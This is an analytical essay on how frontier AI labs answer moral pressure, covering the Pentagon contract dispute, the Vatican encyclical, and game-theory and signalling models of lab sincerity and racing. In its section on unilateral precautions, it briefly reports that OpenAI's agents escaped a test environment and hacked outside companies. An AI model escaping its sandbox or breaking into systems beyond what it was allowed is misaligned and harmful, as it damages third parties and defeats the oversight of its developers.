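# How AI Labs Respond to Moral Pressure: Public Statements and Competitive Strategy

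## Where the pressure comes from and how to read a company's answer

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical, a formal teaching letter, on artificial intelligence. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also spoke at the event. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) thanked the Church for taking up the subject and said that every frontier lab, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing.

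Frontier labs are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They face moral pressure, meaning demands that they change their conduct because it is wrong, whether or not the law requires the change. Their leaders often reply much as Olah did, with stated agreement, which is a public claim to share the critic's values or concern. Some observers believe the claim and blame competition when the companies fail to act on it. Others consider it a sales strategy. Others think private companies should not be settling such questions at all, however sincere their leaders are. Judging between these views requires knowing who applies the pressure, what a company stands to lose, and how much anyone can learn from a statement.

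### Who applies the pressure

Governments can apply the strongest pressure. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its model Claude. Bond and Brumfiel (2026), in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, reported that if Anthropic refused, officials threatened to end a contract worth up to $200 million, to label the company a "supply chain risk", which could shut it out of other government work, and to compel it to comply under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that a national security directive in June instructed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

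Officials made a moral case as well as a commercial threat. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of lying and putting the nation's safety at risk. A lab can therefore face contradictory moral demands from different critics.

Users can leave overnight. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic lost its contract. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) used data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower to calculate that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% the next day, February 28, compared with an average daily rise of 9% over the previous month. One-star reviews rose 775%. The operator of an Instagram account called "quitGPT" told Axios that it had gained about 10,000 followers (*Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*,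 2026). The damage looks smaller relative to the size of the business, since Lee also found that ChatGPT's daily US users were only about 2% below the previous week's and that its mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's.

Employees can sign letters, speak publicly or resign, and a lab cannot easily replace its senior researchers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that many OpenAI staff signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and that some wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to them. A post by one OpenAI research scientist, who did not think the deal "was worth it", drew nearly 500,000 views.

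Campaigners mostly target a company's reputation, and they time their campaigns for effect. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) gives the statement's central charge, which is that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". More than 1,000 people signed the statement, including Nobel laureates. The share sale still raised over $81 billion, the most in history, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) in the center's own newsletter. Any harm the statement may have done to Anthropic's reputation with investors was too small to stop them from buying.

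Religious bodies can pressure AI labs by giving or withholding moral standing before a very large audience, though they have no contracts to cancel. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered by AI labs alone* observed that the encyclical offers a framing but names no policies. This makes it easy for a lab to agree, since endorsing a framing doesn't commit it to anything outsiders could later check.

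### Seven kinds of answer

Companies answer in more ways than agreeing, and recent cases supply an example of each.

- They agree with the critic. On the morning of February 27, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that his company shared Anthropic's "red lines", the uses a company says it will refuse whatever the price.
- They invite the critic in. Olah closed his Vatican speech by asking for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing".
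- They make a commitment. Starting in July 2023, AI companies gave the White House a set of eight voluntary commitments, published promises that no law enforced.
- They amend a decision. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) carries an update of March 2, three days after the deal, which added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance through commercially bought personal data.
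- They dispute the charge. In November 2026 Amodei denied wanting humanity to give up its free will to AI and called the idea "absurd", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026).
- They counter-attack. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that had received subpoenas in its court fight with Elon Musk. The groups called this intimidation. OpenAI's Jason Kwon, as The Decoder reported, said the company wanted evidence of conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, so the label is itself in dispute.
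- They stay silent. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, promised a fuller explanation of the Pentagon contract and then told a questioner that she was under no obligation to share its language, The Intercept (2026) reported.

One company can give several of these answers within days. Between a Friday and the following Tuesday, OpenAI agreed with Anthropic's limits, signed with the Pentagon, amended the deal and declined to publish the full text. Altman conceded in a memo he shared on social media that the timing "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Friday interview alone would have given readers only a small part of the company's answer.

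Stated agreement is also different from alignment, which in AI research usually means making a model behave as its developers intend. A model could follow its developers' intentions perfectly while doing surveillance work that campaigners find abhorrent. A lab's leaders may also sincerely share a critic's values but not know how to build them into a model. Olah told his Vatican audience that his team, which studies how models work internally, keeps finding things that are "mysterious, even unsettling".

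### Cheap talk

*Long Cheap Talk*, an economics paper by Aumann and Hart (2003), defines cheap talk as plain conversation that is "unmediated, non-binding, and payoff-irrelevant". Speakers lose nothing by making such statements, so both sincere and insincere speakers can make them.

Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver whose response affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the receiver can learn more when the two sides want similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if their interests coincide, but the receiver learns nothing useful from the message if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

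Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A regulator wants restrictions set at exactly that level, while the lab wants them 0.1 lower, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. The lab cannot credibly report the exact number, because it would understate the danger and the regulator would correct for that. At most, it can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator then sets restrictions at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.7, the lab wants 0.6, which is equally far from both settings, so a lab on either side of the line gains nothing by lying. If the lab instead wants restrictions 0.25 lower than the regulator does, the dividing line moves up to 1, so the lab reports "low" whatever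 it knows and the regulator learns nothing.

In this example, an admission is more informative than a reassurance, because "high" narrows the danger to the top three-tenths of the scale, while "low" narrows it only to the bottom seven-tenths. Olah's concession about incentives deserves some weight for the same reason, since it seems to run against his company's interest. It deserves less weight if candour itself wins customers, recruits or friendly regulators, because the lab then gains by admitting things.

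Real statements are also seldom entirely without consequences for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to claims that a speaker can withhold but cannot falsify, because listeners can verify them. A speech at a ceremony belongs near the first end and a published contract near the second. OpenAI's Pentagon announcement fell in between, since it quoted several clauses and kept the rest of the contract private.

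### Costly signals

An act may work where talk fails. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell how able applicants are before hiring them. In his example, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2. Education of amount *y* costs the less able *y* and the more able *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount of education, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else.

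A less able applicant gets 1 without the schooling and 2 − *y*\* with it, and so does not study if *y*\* is above 1. A more able applicant gets 1 without it and 2 − *y*\*/2 with it, and so studies if *y*\* is below 2. When the threshold *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only the more able study, and the employer's guess about each applicant turns out right. The schooling adds nothing to anyone's output in the example. The employer can use it to tell the two groups apart because it costs them different amounts. If it cost them the same, Spence points out, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

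An act is therefore a costly signal only if an insincere company would find it too expensive to copy, however large the bill. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has applied the idea to AI and sorts the costs by how the sender incurs them. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink money at the start, for instance in testing facilities, or accept costs that fall due later, such as continuing verification. It can also take on up-front costs that it can recover over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret. CSET's definition is wider than Spence's because it also counts statements, provided that the speaker would lose something by backing down.

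Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview may be an example of a costly response to moral pressure. In April 2026 the company withheld its most capable model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities and gave access only to selected technology partners, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Giving up general sales looks expensive, though the partners still got the model, and the publicity from having built something too dangerous for general release may have been valuable.

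Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon raises a similar difficulty. The refusal put a large contract at risk, but Anthropic's consumer business then grew. Lee found that Claude's US downloads rose 37% and 51% on two successive days, and that revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose 28% and 25%. An insincere company might also take such a stand if it expected the stand to pay for itself. Judging Anthropic's sincerity therefore requires knowing what it expected when it refused, which can't be determined from later download figures.

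Spence also assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to have a reason to build a reputation for honesty. Frontier labs are few and make public statements all the time. If a lab breaks its word, people may trust its next promise less, so even its talk carries some risk, though only if somebody notices the breach and remembers it.

### Decoupling

Both theories treat a company as a single mind that is either sincere or not. The sociology paper *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) instead argues that organisations adopt policies, offices and programmes partly because society expects them, and that having them brings legitimacy whether or not they work. These structures often get in the way of daily work, so organisations decouple the two, keeping the policy in public view while practice goes on unchanged. Goals become vague, as in the paper's example "Hospitals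 treat, not cure, patients". Inspection becomes a ceremony, and managers avoid collecting the data that would expose the gap between policy and practice.

A company's practice can differ from its stated policy without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan say that the good faith in such organisations "is in no way fraudulent", and that it may get people to do their best in an awkward situation. An AI company's safety staff could believe every word of its policy while the product teams work to a different timetable. Evidence that a lab's leaders are sincere therefore wouldn't show that the lab does what they say.

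The theory also predicts that organisations of this kind will try to minimise inspection. Labs' voluntary commitments fit the prediction fairly well. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that the labs define safety themselves, grade their own compliance and decide what the grades mean, without having to justify their decisions to any outside body. It also notes that several labs have delayed or restricted releases after internal evaluations, so the policies have some effect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises. Fifteen got the point for tools that identify content made with their own systems, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations, which can reveal problems with a company's own product.

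### How far a statement should move belief

Statements of concern are weak evidence of sincerity if insincere firms issue them almost as often as sincere ones do. Suppose that 50 of 100 firms are sincere, so an observer who knows nothing else gives any one firm a 50% chance of being sincere. If all 50 sincere firms and 45 of the 50 insincere ones would issue a statement, hearing one should raise the observer's estimate to only 50/95, or about 53%.

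Now take an act so costly that only two in ten insincere firms would go through with it, while every sincere firm would. Fifty sincere firms act, and so do ten insincere ones. Belief after seeing the act is 50/60, about 83%. The same method covers less tidy cases:

| What the observer sees | Sincere firms that would do it | Insincere firms that would do it | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public statement | 10 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 53% |
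| A costly act | 10 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 83% |
| A costly act that some sincere firms cannot afford | 6 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 75% |
| An act that firms expect to pay for itself | 10 in 10 | 7 in 10 | 59% |

Nobody has measured these shares for AI companies, and disagreements about the labs are often disagreements about the third column. The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. An observer who starts at 20% moves only to 22% after hearing the statement, but to 56% after seeing the costly act.

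Ten statements would raise belief in a firm's sincerity from 50% to 74% if each were independent evidence, but ten statements from one press office are closer to a single statement made ten times, so they should raise it by less. Silence would be very informative, because if every sincere firm speaks up, a firm that says nothing must be insincere. Insincere firms therefore have a good reason to speak up too.

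### Four tests

When a company says it shares a critic's concern, the first of four questions to ask is whether it gives something up to act on that concern. The sacrifice counts only if the company could foresee it and a less sincere rival would have refused to make it.

One test of a company's answer is whether it says the same thing in private. Staff memos, and to some extent investor filings, have different audiences from a speech at the Vatican, and a company that takes a position only for show has less reason to repeat it there. In an internal note on February 26, Altman sought the same exclusions on surveillance and autonomous weapons that he endorsed on television the next morning, according to a person familiar with the note who described it to Bond and Brumfiel. That counts in his favour, but only partly, because executives know that memos leak.

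A reader can judge a commitment by whether it lasts. A company gives up little on the day it makes one. Keeping it requires sacrifice when a competitor ships first or a customer insists, and a company that rewrites the promise at that point has avoided the sacrifice.

The test for decoupling is whether a lab's conduct changes, and a lab can fail it even if its leaders are entirely sincere. Anthropic's critics have pressed hardest on this point. The blogger So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that leaders who see a sizable chance of catastrophe and build the technology anyway take on a duty to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that they say force them to race. To answer such a charge, a company has to point to something it did differently after it agreed with its critics.

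## The view that labs are sincere but constrained by competition

### Olah's account of the incentives

People who run AI labs tend to explain the gap between their words and their conduct by pointing to their rivals. Olah gave a broader explanation at the Vatican on May 25, 2026. He said that labs have to stay commercially viable and keep up with the research frontier, that they face geopolitical pressure, and that the people in them feel "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He believes many of those people sincerely intend to do right, and that the incentives will influence them anyway.

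He asked for outside critics for that reason. He also wanted help with three questions that he doesn't think computer scientists can settle. The first was how to share the gains from AI with the global poor when a handful of rich countries develop it, and he admitted that no mechanism for this exists. The second was what a flourishing human life would look like once AI is widespread. The third was what the models themselves are, since his team finds internal states in them that function somewhat like joy, fear or grief.

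In the speech, Olah made an admission and a request but did not name anything that Anthropic would do differently. The idea that labs are only reacting to each other also does not account well for pride and ambition. A founder who wants to be first would still want that if every rival slowed down, so an agreement between companies would not remove that incentive.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, led the rewriting of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling catastrophic risks. The earlier version would have required Anthropic to slow down or pause unilaterally if it found that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked those capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. He was arguing for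 removing the requirement, which gave him a reason to stress its drawbacks, but the admission was also awkward for his employer.

### Why a careful lab builds the technology at all

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic decided that a conscientious person should enter the business, though someone who accepts Olah's description might decide the opposite. OpenAI states in its charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects society, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2025) quoted the same line in a letter to California's attorney general defending its corporate restructuring.

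Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives fuller reasons for working on large models. Anthropic argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how each method changes as models grow. It also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only work on them will produce convincing evidence of it. The company wants an organisation that can put safety research into products quickly. It acknowledges that working on large models might bring dangerous technology sooner, but argues that too much caution would leave safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

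Amodei has since put more weight on who would build AI if Anthropic didn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that abstaining from building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic responded by trying to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice.

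This argument holds only if others would have built the technology almost as fast anyway and the careful lab's influence outweighs whatever speed it adds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, found that the statement didn't discuss what founders, funders and employees stand to gain from going faster. He thought that a company claiming it would resist such incentives should justify that claim to readers at length. Olah concedes in his speech that the incentives exist but doesn't provide this justification.

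Anthropic's technical reasons also don't show that safety researchers must belong to a company that sells frontier models. They show only that the researchers must be able to work on those models, which an outside institute could do if somebody made the labs give it access.

Every new entrant can use the same argument. If each founder who feels more careful than the rest starts a lab, careful founders end up racing one another. OpenAI's charter addresses this problem with a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The promise would typically apply once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause could end a two-lab race without a treaty, although OpenAI would decide whether the rival deserved its help. Altman (2026) doesn't repeat the promise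 in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which makes restraint depend on more people agreeing to it.

### Why one lab's pause might change little

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark and published in June 2026, makes the most detailed case against one lab pausing alone. They think slowing AI development would probably be good if it could work, since the company's own data suggest that AI is already helping to build better AI faster. But a slowdown that only lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A single lab could pause immediately, they write, but this would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. Quartz reported that Clark, speaking to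 CNN, compared his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

According to Favaro and Clark, a credible pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Verification looks like the hardest part, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, the inputs have many other uses, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a sign that verification can work, but add that such regimes took decades to build.

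Anthropic said it "expects" that it would slow down or pause if such verification systems existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This promise requires nothing of the company until the systems exist, so its value depends on how hard the company works to create them. Anthropic said its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would study what the systems require and help build them.

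Anthropic had already used similar reasoning in February, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. It blamed the change on a "collective action problem" and warned that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe if others carried on without strong protections. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so the company had loosened its rules in anticipation.

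Even by the labs' own reasoning, a country or company with a lead has some room to slow down. Amodei accepted this in September, when he and the leaders of rival labs endorsed a slower pace. He wrote that the lead of US companies over authoritarian states limits how much democracies can slow down (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By that reasoning, a six-month lead allows a delay of up to six months.

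### The race in numbers

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two labs each choose between racing and pacing, the labs' word in 2026 for deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. The numbers below stand for everything each lab cares about, including profit and avoiding disaster.

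| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B paces itself, Lab A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pacing itself. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing itself. Racing is better for Lab A whatever Lab B does, and Lab B faces the same choice. So even if neither lab is greedy or dishonest, both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both paced themselves.

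In this example, racing earns a lab 1 more than pacing, whatever its rival does. If an inspector imposes a penalty of 5 on any racer it catches, pacing becomes the better choice once the chance of getting caught exceeds 20%, because the expected penalty is then greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, the chance would have to exceed 50%. If training runs are so easy to hide that the inspector catches only one racer in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 20, which is five times what a lab earns by racing while its rival paces.

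Labs could also keep pacing without an inspector if they faced the choice repeatedly and could see what the other had done. Suppose each lab decides to race in every later round once the other has raced. A lab that races first then gains 1 now and loses 2 in each later round, so pacing holds as long as the chance of another round stays above one in three. But a lone racer might win so decisively that there is no later round, which seems to be the risk behind Favaro and Clark's warning about a secret racer inheriting the lead.

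Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of today's race. He says that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem. That position is hard to reconcile with the wording of the policy he redrafted. His objection would matter if, for example, Lab B were trailing and got 2 if both labs raced but only 1 if both paced, because pacing would keep it in second place. With the same penalty of 5, the inspector would then need a more than 60% chance of catching Lab B to make pacing Lab B's best choice whatever Lab A did.

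The payoff of 0 for a lab that paces alone is also open to dispute. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated", though he agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If the payoff were 2 instead of 0, a lab facing a racer would do better to pace, so racing would no longer be the best choice in every case.

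### Rules that would bind everyone

A lab that wants to slow down but would lose ground to competitors by doing so alone has good reason to ask for a law. In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a set level of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and for the ability to automate AI research in ways that could accelerate the other dangers. The government could block a model's release if it judged the risks unacceptable. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

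Amodei also explained why he hadn't asked for this sooner. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so an early law could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic instead backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping the disclosed information would help lawmakers write better rules later. Amodei now considers disclosure insufficient. He also argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, so each needs checks on its power.

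The proposal fits the view that labs are sincere but constrained, because it would subject Anthropic to the same tests as its competitors. Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for it and for a separate plan on job losses. Providing that money would show more commitment than a statement alone. An established company may still gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, so backing regulation doesn't establish its motive.

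The plan would also solve only part of the problem that Favaro and Clark described. It lets the government stop a release, but a lab could still train new models and use them internally to build better ones. And American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. To address this, Amodei suggests a coalition of democracies that share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. This is meant to hold China back and preserve American labs' lead without requiring China's agreement.

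### What the argument excuses

If competition explains why a sincere lab races, an insincere lab can use the same explanation as cover. Suppose a lab cares only about market share, and its payoff is 2 if both labs pace or both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it paces alone. It will race and can express the same regret as the sincere lab, so an outsider watching both can't tell which one is sincere.

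The two labs would respond differently to enforcement. An enforceable agreement raises the sincere lab's payoff from 1 to 3, while the other lab's payoff stays at 2 and it has to accept inspectors. With a penalty of 5, the sincere lab starts pacing once the chance of detection exceeds 20%, but the other does so only above 40%. A lab's response to moderate enforcement would therefore reveal something about its motives. Until such enforcement exists, observers can learn more from how a lab responds to proposals that would bind it than from how it describes its situation.

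*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises the same worry about the February revision, that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that companies won't keep. Karnofsky replies that a company which made a commitment only to look good would abandon it anyway as soon as keeping it hurt the company. He concedes that regulators may now dismiss companies' safety recommendations as empty talk. They may also conclude that they can't leave safety to companies, and he considers both conclusions mostly true.

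### Who started the race

Some of the people who cite the race helped to start it. According to Anthropic's 2023 statement, several of its future founders worked out scaling laws in 2019, which showed that developers could predictably make AI systems more capable by making them larger and training them on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. Anthropic has also benefited from the competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei describes, with two profitable quarters in a row and a share sale on the way.

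The labs can answer that helping to start a race doesn't give them the power to stop it. Karnofsky adds that the leading lab is the most credible one to propose a mutual slowdown, so Anthropic's commercial success could make one easier to arrange. He has a point, but the leader would also lose the least from an agreement that kept every lab in its current position.

Anthropic can also cite an early case of restraint. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. The company gave up a head start without asking anyone else to do the same. Its rivals kept developing their own models in the meantime, as one would expect if competition constrains labs.

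### What a lab can do without its rivals

That episode also shows that the argument against pausing unilaterally applies only to long halts at the frontier. Labs can take many demanding precautions without anyone else's agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. Karnofsky credits the earlier version of Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did this work without a treaty, even though it took effort from many teams and sometimes blocked legitimate customers.

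*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Karnofsky replies that a precaution should reduce risk enough to justify its commercial cost, and that a pause by one company would not currently do so. He expects it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would probably help its competitors raise money and recruit. He also describes a wide gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to persuade others that it is dangerous. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later,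 after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work in that position would have little evidence with which to persuade a sceptical government.

This is a serious reason against promising to pause at a fixed threshold, but it also means a lab might never find the evidence strong enough to stop. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could become the right choice for a lab. He has written a private document on the circumstances that would call for this and may adapt it for publication. Until he does, outsiders can't use it to judge whether those circumstances exist.

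## The view that moral statements serve competitive strategy

Critics point out that a company can profit from expressing concern. A statement of concern might delay a law, or encourage one that hurts competitors more. It might also reassure buyers, attract staff or make a product sound powerful. Only some of these advantages require the company to behave better, so it matters which one a critic has in mind.

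### Promises in place of laws

Ethics washing means using ethical language or ethics bodies to improve a reputation or prevent regulation without changing conduct to match. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate technology had turned to ethics as the easy option. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She accepted no responsibility for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead.

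Wagner also criticised the European Commission, which planned to base voluntary AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it didn't simply call on companies to implement those rights. People would have no legal recourse if a company ignored the guidelines, and he expected the Commission to act only after frequent and public violations.

He didn't dismiss ethics, but he set six minimum conditions for taking a company's ethical framework seriously. The company should involve affected groups early and regularly, accept independent outside oversight, and explain how it reaches decisions. It should justify its choice of values and keep the list stable. It should not use ethics as a substitute for human rights, and it should say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Olah's request for informed critics partly meets the first condition. The labs'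 voluntary commitments mostly fail the second, because the labs grade their own compliance.

A company can also head off a law by actually restraining itself. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) based an economic theory of this on the expense of campaigning for a law. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigners would have to spend 4 to win it. If a company voluntarily provides benefits worth 6, the law would add only 4, so campaigners would gain nothing by fighting for it. The public is as well off as it would have been after a successful campaign, and the company has avoided the rest of the law. If campaigning cost only 1, the company would have to offer 9.

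Maxwell and colleagues therefore predict that firms will show more restraint as the threat of regulation grows. They tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, measuring the threat by membership of conservation groups, and found that firms released less as the threat increased.

The public benefits from this bargain only if the company keeps its promise. In the example, if a company promises 6 and delivers 2, the public ends up 4 worse off than it would have been with a campaign, unless somebody notices in time to start one. Campaigners can check the toxic releases of American factories, which have to report them, but they can check much less of what happens inside an AI lab.

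### Rules that cost rivals more

The opposite accusation is that a lab wants regulation. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state laws that was damaging startups.

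Trump's AI advisor accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in response to an essay by the company's Jack Clark. Clark had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Dave Lee's Bloomberg column *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, an investor, also defended the company and that Amodei rebutted the claims.

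The mechanism Sacks had in mind is that a safety law can burden a startup more than a large company. If a law requires safety tests costing $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.2% of it on them, while a startup with revenue of $40 million spends half. If the large company already runs the tests, the law adds almost nothing to its costs.

Anthropic has backed state disclosure laws, so the dispute is about its reasons. How much these rules hurt startups depends on which ones they cover. Amodei's proposal of June 2026 applies only to models above a set level of computing power, so it would spare a startup that builds products on another company's model. It would burden a new company trying to reach the frontier, the kind of startup Anthropic has most reason to fear. Sacks is a venture capitalist and works in an industry that benefits when startups face fewer rules.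 Neither his interests nor Anthropic's make their claims false.

### Customers and recruits

Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, writes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has helped it win large companies as customers. According to Kahn, many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which most businesses want.

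This mechanism is less cynical than ethics washing. Customers who use a model every day will notice if it is unreliable, so the company has to do at least some of the work it talks about. But customers reward only the safety they can see or benefit from. A bank cares whether a model follows instructions, but has less reason to pay for safeguards against a stranger using the same model to make a weapon. A company motivated only by sales would work hard on making the model follow instructions and much less on those safeguards.

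Moral statements may also help a lab recruit. A researcher who fears the technology could be more willing to build it at a company that shares the fear, perhaps for less money than a rival would have to offer. OpenAI employees' open letter in support of Anthropic suggests that some researchers care about a lab's moral position. Employees can see more of a company's conduct than outsiders can, so a lab that uses its values to recruit risks losing people if it abandons those values.

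### Doom marketing

Critics use "doom marketing" to mean advertising a product's power by warning about that power. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes the charge against Anthropic as "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

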